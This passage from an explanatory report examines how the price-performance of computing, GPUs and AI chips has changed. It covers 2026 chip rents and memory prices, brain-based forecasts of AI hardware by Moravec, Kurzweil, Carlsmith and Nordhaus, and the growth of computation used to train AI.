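| Slow adoption | 5% | 1.04 |
| Top500 supercomputers | 45% | 1.15 |
| Fast adoption | 50% | 1.21 |

The assumed speed of GPU adoption makes little difference before 2015 but a great deal afterwards. With fast adoption, the combined index improves as quickly as GPUs alone, even though processors that barely improved still make up half of it. The share of GPUs is rising, so the index also includes the saving from moving work to the cheaper kind of chip. This is a real but one-time saving for the people who switch.

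Hampton (2023), in *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle*, estimates that computation had become about 100 times cheaper since 2000 on cautious assumptions, and closer to 300 times cheaper assuming faster growth in GPU use. An economist studying office productivity might reasonably choose the lower figure. AI developers do nearly all their heavy computation on GPUs and similar chips, so for them it makes sense to give these chips a weight close to 100 percent.

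Other collections of prices also show a slowdown. AI Impacts compared four long-run records and found that they agreed on a tenfold gain roughly every four years since the 1990s. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the records rest largely on Moravec's data and a third is a Wikipedia table whose 2015 figure AI Impacts could not confirm after half an hour of trying. For about 2011 to 2017, AI Impacts estimated a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years, or between 15 and 26 percent a year. Coyle and Hampton's figures for ordinary processors before 2015 and for GPUs after 2015 both fall in that range.

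### Specialised circuits and lower precision

The GPU figures above all count operations on 32-bit numbers. AI developers now mostly use numbers with fewer bits and circuits that a 32-bit count leaves out, so these figures probably understate the progress that matters to them.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) compared how fast AI chips run with shorter number formats and with ordinary 32-bit numbers. The shorter formats use tensor cores, circuits built only to multiply tables of numbers. On average, chips ran about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, 13 times with 8-bit and 18 times with 4-bit. Since 32-bit speed had been doubling every 2.3 years, an eightfold gain equals about seven years of progress at that rate.

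Shorter numbers explain only part of this. On Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is about 15 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Halving the number of bits would account for a factor of about two. Most of the rest comes from the specialised design, including circuits that use less of the chip for moving data.

Neither kind of gain can go on for long. Manufacturers can enlarge and refine tensor cores, but they can't repeat the jump that came from first adding them. Halving precision three times takes a number from 32 bits to four, and two more halvings leave one bit, the minimum. The average speedup also shrinks as precision falls, and the step from 8 bits to 4 adds only about 40 percent. Rounding errors can make a model less accurate, so developers often train at higher precision than they use to run the finished model.

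The choice of unit can matter more than the choice of data. Epoch AI, in a 2022 review of earlier work, cites one analysis from 2019 in which GPU computation per dollar doubled every 4.4 years with 32-bit numbers and every 1.8 years with 16-bit numbers and a faster combined operation. Those are growth rates of 17 and 47 percent a year. (Epoch AI suspected that the faster figure owed something to a sample of nine chips.)

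The spread is even wider for newer chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra of 2025 is only about 1.2 times as fast as its H200 of 2024 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI has also built an index of how many requests a chip could serve at once when running AI agents, which keep very long documents in memory. The GB300, a version of the Blackwell Ultra, has eight times the capacity of the H200 on that index, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index comes from a model of the hardware, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real AI model, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput.

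Much of the gap between a chip's advertised and actual speed comes from memory. A chip has to fetch numbers before it can multiply them, and in Epoch AI's 2023 data the speed of fetching doubled about every four years. At the rates in that data, arithmetic becomes 20 times as fast over ten years and fetching less than six times as fast, so the arithmetic units spend more of their time waiting. Epoch AI cites estimates that training runs use between 20 and 70 percent of a chip's advertised speed. Price-performance figures almost always use the advertised speed, so they may overstate the gain in useful work when memory limits speed.

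### Energy use and physical limits

Since Dennard scaling ended, heat has limited what designers can do with more transistors. A chip that can't draw more power can become faster only by doing more computation per unit of energy, so energy efficiency is a good guide to how much faster chips can still become.

Koomey planned to study the cost of computing, but found that Nordhaus had already done so and studied energy use instead. *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time* (Koomey, 2010) combines Nordhaus's performance data with measurements of electricity use, some of them from old computers in Koomey's in-laws' basement. Computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.6 years since the 1940s, or grown by 54 percent a year. The trend fits the data closely, even across the change from vacuum tubes to transistors. Koomey attributes it to smaller components,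 which are faster and use less energy because fewer electrons have to travel a shorter distance.

His data stop in 2009, too early to show much of what happened after Dennard scaling ended. AI chips have improved more slowly since. In *Trends in machine learning hardware*, Epoch AI found that their efficiency in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every three years, while their speed doubled every 2.3 years. The difference implies that each year's chips drew about 7 percent more power than the previous year's. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* reports that efficiency doubles every two years for 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores. As with price, part of that faster rate comes from specialisation.

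Koomey compared the trend with a theoretical limit calculated by the physicist Richard Feynman, which in 1985 was 10<sup>11</sup> times what computers of the day had achieved. By 2009, computers had improved by a factor of less than 10<sup>5</sup>, leaving room for at least a millionfold improvement. At 40 percent a year, that would take 41 years, so computers would reach the limit around 2050 at the earliest.

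Nobody has a design that reaches Feynman's physical limit, though, and practical obstacles are likely to come sooner. A transistor has to be at least several atoms wide, and Coyle and Hampton already saw signs that Moore's law was slowing. Manufacturers can keep adding chips to a system after that, but this does not by itself make computation cheaper.

### Epoch AI's estimates for AI chips

Epoch AI has published several estimates of how fast computation per dollar improves, and the latest is noticeably higher than the rest:

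| Estimate | Chips | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 470 GPUs of all kinds, 2006–2021 | 33% |
| 2023 | 33 chips used for AI, since 2010 | 39% |
| 2024 | Leading data-centre GPUs, with their servers | 30% |
| 2026 | 24 AI chips, by spending, 2023–2025 | 49% |

The 2022 estimate fits a single trend line to data that Coyle and Hampton later fitted with a break in 2015. Its doubling time of 2.46 years matches the whole period but doesn't show that growth slowed from 39 percent a year to 21 percent. AI researchers had used 26 of the GPUs in the data set, and among these Epoch AI found faster growth, about 40 percent a year. It warned that this might only reflect laboratories buying better chips as their budgets grew.

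For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI changed its method. It estimated how many of each chip buyers bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, added up their computing speed, and divided the sum by the total spent. It estimated that computing speed per dollar grew 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. The series stops at the end of 2025 because later sales estimates were not yet complete.

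Precision is probably the main reason for the higher figure. The 2022 and 2023 estimates both count 32-bit operations, so they leave out tensor cores and shorter numbers. The 2026 estimate multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The H100, for example, does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations, so its score is about the same either way (990 × 16 = 1,980 × 8). Doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore doesn't raise a chip's score, but the extra speed from its specialised circuits still counts.

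The samples also differ, with gaming cards making up much of the 2022 data and the 2026 data containing only AI chips. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) counts more of what a buyer needs. Epoch AI says it divided the price of a complete Nvidia server with eight GPUs by eight. Including the rest of the server tends to lower the growth rate, just as including drives and ports slowed the fall in official computer prices.

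Weighting by purchases mostly changes when a new chip counts. The older studies count it from the day of its release, while the 2026 series counts it when people buy it in quantity, which makes the line uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while people were mostly buying H100s, and then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation. The fitted trend is sensitive to the method because the series covers only 12 quarters and one change of generation. Using only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40 percent a year, which is well below the headline figure but still inside the interval.

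A comparison over a longer period gives some support to the 49 percent figure. In inflation-adjusted dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times its performance, again measured in bits. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times higher, a gain of 49 percent a year over the nine years between them. Two chips are a small sample, but the match suggests that the recent rate is not just a result of the switch to Blackwell.

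The correction for inflation matters less. Without it, Epoch AI's 2026 figure would be 45 percent. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which charts the 32-bit series, adjusts for consumer prices because no index exists for the goods that AI companies buy. The adjusted price represents what else the money could have bought. Neither series includes the cost of electricity or cooling.

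### Chip rents and memory prices in 2026

Many developers rent computing by the hour, and in 2026 that became more expensive. Figures from the data company Silicon Data, in the Russian report *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), show the rent of an H100 rising from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August. The H100 itself had not changed, and at its full 16-bit speed it performs about 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour:

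- at $2 an hour: 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per dollar
- at $3 an hour: 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per dollar

By this measure, a dollar bought a third less computation after seven months. Epoch AI's series uses purchase prices, so it would not show a rise in rental prices.

Sources agree that rents rose but disagree on how much. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from another data company, Ornn, that put the rise since January at 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent for the newer B200 and 160 percent for the H200. Silicon Data's figures for the B200 imply a rise of less than 20 percent by August. Measures also differ for the same date. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour by one index of transactions, while the median advertised rent was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*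 (2026). S&P Global Energy, which has started to publish daily rents for four Nvidia chips, says prices depend on the provider, the type of service and the contract.

Price changes at individual companies are firmer evidence. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that on 1 October the cloud provider Nebius raised its hourly list price from $3.85 to $4.50 for an H100 and from $7.15 to $8.50 for a B200. It also raised prices by 25 percent for ordinary processors and 41 percent for memory, so the shortage was not confined to GPUs. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in November that some customers renewing long rentals of older chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. She also said that the price AI services charge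 for a given amount of text had fallen by nearly 60 percent since May, so using AI can evidently get cheaper while the hardware gets more expensive.

The rise may have ended late in the year. Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (2026) reported a cut of up to 35 percent. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) traces that figure to a note from the research firm SemiAnalysis. One company's discount doesn't establish a trend, and if Ornn's figures are right, renting a B200 would still cost over 40 percent more than in January, even after a 35 percent cut.

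Memory prices rose even faster. IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* reports that contract prices for DRAM, the main working memory of computers, rose about 80 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 40 percent in the third. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that the market researcher TrendForce forecast a further rise of 10 to 15 percent for conventional DRAM in the fourth quarter. Together, these increases would nearly triple the price in nine months.

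TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and storage chips will take up 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. If those estimates are roughly right, the price of arithmetic alone is no longer a good measure of what an AI system costs. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that in November TrendForce still expected DRAM prices to rise in the first half of 2027, though by less each quarter, and then to rise slightly or stay level.

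### Prices and production costs

Rents were higher in 2026 because customers wanted more computing than providers could supply, not because chips had become harder to make. Manufacturers had built the older H100s years before, so their production cost could not have changed. Memory makers also gave priority to the expensive memory that goes into AI chips, which left less capacity for ordinary DRAM.

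Shortages can raise production costs indirectly. IT之家 relays a report that Nvidia was considering stacks of eight memory layers instead of 12 for a future chip, the Rubin Ultra. The same supply of memory would be enough for 50 percent more chips, each with a third less memory, but the shorter stacks would cost 10 to 20 percent more per unit of capacity. Such a chip might keep the same advertised speed per dollar and still be worse at work that needs a lot of memory.

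The cost of making an AI chip is mostly a trade secret, but Nvidia's accounts give a rough idea. In the quarter to late October 2026, the company had a gross margin of 74.8 percent, according to Observer, so it spent about $25 on making its products for every $100 of sales. That figure excludes research and averages over everything Nvidia sells. If the margin fell to 50 percent with costs unchanged, the price would halve and performance per dollar would double. On Epoch AI's trend, technical progress takes 1.7 years to double performance per dollar.

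Profit margins also distort comparisons between manufacturers. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI values those chips at what the companies pay their suppliers, but it values Nvidia's at the price customers pay. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia's GB300 delivers 2.3 times. Removing a 75 percent margin from the GB300's price would raise its figure to about 9. This rough calculation shows that Google's apparent lead could come entirely from Nvidia's profits.

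A forecast of how much computing AI developers can afford next year should use the price they will pay, including sellers' profits. For a ten-year forecast, production cost is the better guide, because high margins attract competitors, who push prices down. Coyle and Hampton saw this happen in British cloud computing, where prices fell fastest around the end of 2013, when new providers entered the market. Changes in the chips contributed little to that large drop.

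## Forecasts based on matching the human brain's computing power

A forecaster can't get a date from the price of computation without choosing an amount of it to aim for. The oldest target is the human brain. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's work, extends the hardware trend, and finds the year when a machine of a chosen price will reach that speed:

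years to wait = log(speed needed / speed available now) / log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose the brain is a million times as fast as the computers now on sale at the chosen price. If computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.8 a year, computers at that price will match the brain's speed in 23.5 years. If it grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, they will take 41 years.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

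Hans Moravec, whose formula Nordhaus used to rate early computers, worked on robot vision. He therefore started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and vision programs do a similar job. His calculation, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), goes as follows:

- detections per image: about 1 million, because each fibre of the optic nerve reports edges or movement in one patch of the image
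- images per second: about 10
- instructions a vision program needs for each detection: about 100
- retina: 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second
- whole brain, about 100,000 times as large: 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second

Scaling up from the retina to the brain is the least certain step in Moravec's estimate. By his figures, the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons (nerve cells) as the retina, so scaling by neurons would give 10<sup>12</sup>, a hundredth of his answer. He scaled by volume instead because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger. That is a reasonable guess, but he had no evidence that larger neurons do proportionally more computing.

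*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how Moravec's forecasts changed. In 1974 he put the brain at 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a computer that fast in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer to match the brain in about 20 years. In the mid-1980s he raised his estimate of the brain's speed to 10<sup>13</sup> and predicted a $10,000 machine that could match it by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the estimate to 10<sup>14</sup> and predicted a $1,000 machine by about 2030.

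Moravec's forecast moved more than 40 years later, mainly because he stopped expecting anyone to pay for a giant computer. Forecasters using this method must choose the machine's price, which facts about the brain don't determine, and their choice strongly affects the date. If computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.8 a year, a $100 million machine reaches any given speed about 18 years before a $2,000 one, and the gap widens to 32 years if the factor is 1.4.

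### Kurzweil's accelerating trend

The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted the connections between neurons instead. He assumed 100 trillion of them, each making 200 calculations per second, which gives the 20 million billion (2 × 10<sup>16</sup>) he uses in Edge's *The Singularity*. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second for a simulation that reproduces what each region of the brain does, and about 10<sup>19</sup> for one that includes the important details of every neuron and connection. He expected $1,000 to buy 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second around 2023, and one cent to buy as much around 2037.

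Kurzweil believed that the growth rate was rising. In his model, faster computers add to the knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge makes the next computers faster. This alone gives steady exponential growth. He also assumed that the money spent on computing grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate rise. The curve he fitted to 20th-century machines gives a yearly growth factor of 1.84 in 2005, the same as Nordhaus's figure for the years from 1995, and 2.14 by 2023.

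The record since then does not support the assumed acceleration. Estimates for GPUs and AI chips put the yearly growth factor between 1.2 and 1.5. Even before 2005, Nordhaus had found a slowdown from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s, which a smooth accelerating curve does not show. The assumption hardly affected the 2023 date, since steady growth at the 2005 rate would have given 2025. It had a larger effect on the date for the one-cent machine, which steady growth would have delayed from 2037 to about 2044.

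Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to arrive later than the hardware for it. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reports that he predicted a machine would pass a Turing test in 2029 and that the "singularity", when he expects machines to transform society, would come in about 2045. In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a person in conversation.

These forecasts are not independent. Kurzweil lists Moravec's computer data among the sources for his chart *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, and Nordhaus took his estimate of the brain's computing power from both men.

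### Carlsmith's range

Joseph Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, examined the question in much more detail for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020), he consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The one he trusted most starts from the brain's mechanisms. Neurons signal to each other with electrical pulses, or spikes, which cross to the next cell at junctions called synapses. He estimated:

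- synapses in the brain: 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>
- spikes reaching each synapse per second: 0.1 to 1
- FLOP needed to reproduce the effect of each spike: 1 to 100
- total: 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s

A computer must also work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allowed between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each of 100 billion neurons, which gives the same range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would be enough, and put the chance that the task requires more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at under 10 percent. He based the second estimate partly on a physical limit. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can erase at most roughly 10<sup>22</sup> bits per second.

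The range could easily be too low. Carlsmith discusses an experiment in which researchers trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed model of a single neuron. The network needed seven layers and required about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s to run. Scaled up to every neuron in the brain, that comes to 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. The researchers thought that a smaller network might also work, and Carlsmith did not treat their result as strong evidence.

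The estimate could also be far too high, which Carlsmith illustrates with a computer chip. Someone who didn't understand Nvidia's V100 GPU might multiply its 20 billion transistors by its billion clock ticks per second, assuming one FLOP per transistor per tick. This would give 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip can do. Counting synapses could cause the same kind of error if the brain uses many of them together to do one simple thing.

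Carlsmith presents 10<sup>15</sup> as an amount of computing that would probably be enough with the right software, not as a minimum. A program that solved problems differently from the brain might need much less.

He found that most earlier estimates fell between 10<sup>12</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup>. Many of them multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate, so if that method is wrong, all of those estimates are wrong.

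### How errors in the estimate change the date

Exponential growth makes the method surprisingly forgiving. The table gives the change in the forecast date if the brain estimate is wrong by various factors:

| Error in the brain estimate | Change in date at 1.4 a year | Change in date at 1.8 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 years | 4 years |
| 100 times | 14 years | 8 years |
| 10,000 times | 27 years | 16 years |

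Even an error of a factor of 100 in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by only 8 to 14 years. Carlsmith's main range spans a factor of 10,000, which corresponds to 16 years of fast growth or 27 years of slow growth.

The growth rate can affect a forecast more than the brain estimate does. In the example at the start, with a millionfold gap, changing the growth factor from 1.8 to 1.4 delays the date by more than 17 years. For forecasters in 2002, the growth rate was therefore a bigger source of uncertainty than the neuroscience.

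### Nordhaus's forecasts of 2002

The March 2002 version of Nordhaus's study ends with a section titled "When Things Begin to Think", where he used his price series to predict when machines would match people. He called these questions "much more speculative" than the rest of the paper, and he cut the discussion to one sentence in the 2007 article. His forecasts are still worth checking because he gave numbers and dates.

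Nordhaus took the human brain to be a "petaflop" machine, capable of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, and about a million times as powerful as the best personal computers of the time. Assuming growth of 80 percent a year, he predicted:

- supercomputers with the brain's speed and storage within six years
- a machine with human computing capabilities for about $2,000 by 2025
- the same machine for $1 by 2035

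The 2025 date follows from his assumptions, since a millionfold gap closes in 23.5 years at 80 percent a year. But cutting the price from $2,000 to $1 at that rate takes nearly 13 more years, which gives 2038 rather than 2035.

IBM's Roadrunner, built for Los Alamos National Laboratory, reached a petaflop less than three months after Nordhaus's six-year forecast period ended. OSTI's *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier* gives the date as 26 May 2008. The machine sustained 1.026 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 64-bit numbers. According to TOP500's *June 2008* (2008), it was the first supercomputer to reach a petaflop.

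The storage forecast was also close. Moravec had put the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, or one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. Roadrunner had 98 terabytes, according to Oil IT Journal's *TOP500—Department of Energy's 'Roadrunner' breaks petaflop*.

Nordhaus was partly lucky, though. The fastest supercomputer of 2001 ran at 7.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. At 80 percent growth a year, reaching a petaflop would have taken 8.4 years, until late 2009. Supercomputers actually doubled in speed every year over this period, so unexpectedly fast growth made up for his optimistic arithmetic. He also mentioned that IBM was aiming to build a petaflop machine by 2003 for an estimated $100 million. Ferguson (2008) gives the same price for Roadrunner in *No Surprise*, so a petaflop machine did cost about $100 million, but it arrived five years later than IBM had planned.

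By Nordhaus's estimate, the Roadrunner supercomputer at Los Alamos equaled the human brain in computing power, but no one had a program that could make it think like a person. The laboratory bought and used it for scientific calculations.

**The $2,000 machine.** Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. Whether it met the forecast depends on the precision, as Nvidia's advertised speeds show. The last column gives the yearly growth since 2002, when by Nordhaus's figures a top personal computer managed about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s:

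| Precision | Trillion operations per second | Share of a petaflop | Yearly growth factor since 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.6 | 0.2% | 1.38 |
| 32-bit | 105 | 10% | 1.65 |
| 16-bit | 210 | 21% | 1.70 |
| 4-bit | 1,680 | 168% | 1.87 |

The card falls short of a petaflop by a factor of about 600 at 64 bits, the precision of the Roadrunner record, but easily exceeds a petaflop at 4 bits. AI developers mostly use the lower precisions, but a forecaster who compares the 2008 result at 64 bits with the 2025 result at 4 bits is using two different tests. At 32 bits, Nordhaus was too optimistic by a factor of ten, which is about seven years of progress at an improvement of 1.4 times a year.

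The growth at 32 bits looks faster than any trend for GPUs because it includes the one-time gain from switching from an ordinary processor to a GPU. Inflation also makes Nordhaus's forecast slightly easier to meet. If he meant 2002 dollars, his $2,000 was worth roughly $3,600 in 2025, enough to buy the card and a computer for it at list prices.

Memory is a much bigger problem. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so matching Moravec's 100 terabytes would take about 3,000 cards, costing $6 million. Moravec had observed that computers had roughly one megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second, and he expected buyers to maintain that ratio. GPUs have far less memory for their speed. Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich, who simulated a network the size of the brain, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its connection strengths. He didn't have that much, so his program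 had to regenerate the wiring at every step.

The $1 machine is very unlikely to arrive by 2035. A petaflop of 4-bit computing cost about $1,200 in 2025. For that price to fall to $1 in ten years, computation per dollar would have to double every year. If it grew by 40% a year, the price would reach $1 in about 2046.

### Comparing the hardware forecasts

The same card provides a check on Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts. The V100 gives an earlier data point. It performs about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, and Carlsmith found it on sale for about $10,000 in 2020.

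| Forecast | Operations per second | Price and date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10<sup>13</sup> | $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | Ten times as much by 2020 |
| Moravec, 1990s | 10<sup>14</sup> | $1,000 by about 2030 | Half as much in 2025 at 32 bits |
| Nordhaus, 2002 | 10<sup>15</sup> | $2,000 by 2025 | A tenth as much at 32 bits, 1.7 times as much at 4 bits |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10<sup>16</sup> | $1,000 around 2023 | In 2025, 1/190 as much at 32 bits, 1/12 at 4 bits |

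Moravec's later forecast was on course to come true early. If computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, it doubles about every two years, and $1,000 would buy 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s around 2027. In 1998 dollars, $1,000 already bought that much in 2025. Desktop computers at the end of the 1990s ran at up to 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second, so his forecast required growth by a factor of only about 1.45 a year. Nordhaus and Kurzweil extrapolated from the exceptional growth of the 1990s, which did not last.

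Moravec's success confirms the part of his argument about hardware prices. The part about intelligence remains open, because nobody can yet test whether 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second is the best estimate of the brain's computing power.

Moravec expected a long delay between affordable hardware and human-level intelligence. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, Moravec (1998) predicted cheap machines with enough computing power in the 2020s, but in *Rise of the Robots* he gave 2050 as the date by which robots with such computers would begin to rival human intelligence. Nordhaus, by contrast, wrote that the $1 machines "will be intelligent, virtually free, essentially weightless", as though they would be intelligent as soon as the hardware existed.

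### Hardware and the search for algorithms

The main objection to this method is that human-level AI also requires the right software. A fast enough computer is at most a necessary condition, and Roadrunner shows that it is not sufficient. Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, argued in the 1970s that computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

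The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* supports the objection that computing power alone is not enough. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle, as scientists still didn't know enough about what the neurons do. But this is weaker evidence about AI than about neuroscience, because an AI developer only has to match what a brain achieves and can ignore how it works.

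Brain-level hardware may not be necessary either. Evolution was limited to slow, unreliable cells and a small energy budget, and engineers with better components might find a way to do the same tasks with less computation. Human-level AI could therefore arrive before a $1,000 computer matches the brain, because a developer might need less computation or might spend much more than $1,000 on it.

Moravec replied that the speed of hardware determines how quickly researchers find the software. He and his colleagues had worked for two decades with computers that ran at about a million instructions per second, too slow for even basic vision in real time. When computers reached 100 million instructions per second in the mid-1990s, robots began to do things that had been impossible, such as driving long distances at high speed. An idea can seem to fail only because nobody can afford the computing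 power to run it on a large enough scale.

In 1998, the fastest supercomputers were already within a factor of 100 of Hans Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but he thought cheaper machines mattered. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. Researchers also need to run many experiments that fail. If computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, a laboratory that can afford one brain-scale experiment a year now can afford 29 a year a decade later. If it grows by a factor of 1.8 a year, the laboratory can afford 357.

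The reply convincingly explains why AI progress speeds up when computing gets cheaper. It gives much less support for a particular date, because nobody knows how many experiments the search will take. More experiments may help only slightly if a few deep ideas are missing, as McCarthy thought, but cheap hardware helps a lot if researchers mostly need to try many variations on ideas they already have.

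Machine learning makes the objection easier to quantify, because developers produce the software by training it and can count the FLOP that training takes. Carlsmith cites the image-recognition network ResNet-152, which uses about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as much. A computer that can run a brain-sized program in real time may therefore be much too slow to train one, and later forecasters have tried to estimate the computation needed for training instead.

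## The growth of computation used to train AI

The price of computation determines only how much a dollar buys. The amount that goes into training a model also depends on how much the developer spends and how long it keeps the chips running:

training compute = speed per dollar × dollars of chips × training time × share of advertised speed achieved

Until about 2010, training compute grew roughly as fast as hardware got cheaper. Since then it has grown much faster, mostly because developers have spent more and trained for longer.

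### OpenAI's estimate of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, is the best-known early measurement of the growth in training computation. It found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. The total increase was over 300,000-fold, whereas doubling every two years would have produced about a sevenfold increase.

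Papers on AI systems seldom reported training compute, so Amodei and Hernandez had to work it out. If a paper described the network in enough detail, they counted the operations. For AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, the count goes as follows:

- steps per image, each a multiplication and an addition: 0.75 billion
- operations per step: 2
- allowance for learning: 3 times as much, because the computer must also work out how to adjust the network after each answer
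- images: 1.2 million, each shown 90 times
- total: 4.9 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP

When the details were missing, they estimated the computation from chip time. AlexNet took five to six days to train on two GPUs, each with a top speed of 1.58 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. If the GPUs achieved a third of that speed, the total is 5.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, almost the same as the other method gives.

Other cases involved more guesswork, and Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be within a factor of two or three. That is accurate enough for a trend this steep, since a threefold error at one end would change the doubling time only from 3.4 months to about 3.7.

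The choice of systems matters more. The series ends with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. Epoch AI later excluded AlphaGo Zero from its own trend because most of the computation went into simulating games to produce training data. Amodei and Hernandez also listed important results that needed little computation. One was the first transformer, which introduced the design behind today's language models and used about 1/20,000 as much computation as AlphaGo Zero.

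In 2019 OpenAI added older systems and found that training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives a doubling time of 21 months for 1952 to 2010, although from only 19 systems. Nordhaus found that computation per dollar has doubled every 18 months or so, on average, since 1945. Spending per training run therefore seems to have stayed about the same, or fallen slightly, for half a century. In those years the price of hardware would have been a good guide to training compute.

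### The objection from cost

Two months after OpenAI published its estimate, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that nobody could pay for such growth for long. His calculation for private companies was:

- cost of AlphaGo Zero, including preliminary experiments: about $10 million
- most that a company could spend on one experiment: $20 billion, roughly the whole research budget of Amazon or Google
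- gap: 2,000-fold
- growth in cost: tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, after allowing for cheaper hardware
- time until the money runs out: 3.7 to 4.6 years

A government willing to spend 1 percent of US output, as the US did on the Manhattan Project at its peak, could sustain this growth for five or six years. Carey thought it could last up to ten years if specialised chips made computation another thousand times cheaper.

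Carey was right that the rate could not last, but growth slowed long before anyone reached his spending limit. Sevilla and colleagues cite Alex Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. By Carey's figures, a training run of that size would have cost around $15 million, less than a thousandth of what he thought a company could afford.

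Epoch AI has tentatively suggested that researchers before 2018 were catching up with existing hardware. Their experiments were small, so they could grow quickly by using more of the available GPUs. Experiments beyond about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP needed large purpose-built clusters, which took longer to set up.

Extending the 3.4-month trend soon gave estimates that were far too high. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, the trend implies a training run of about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 5,000 times less.

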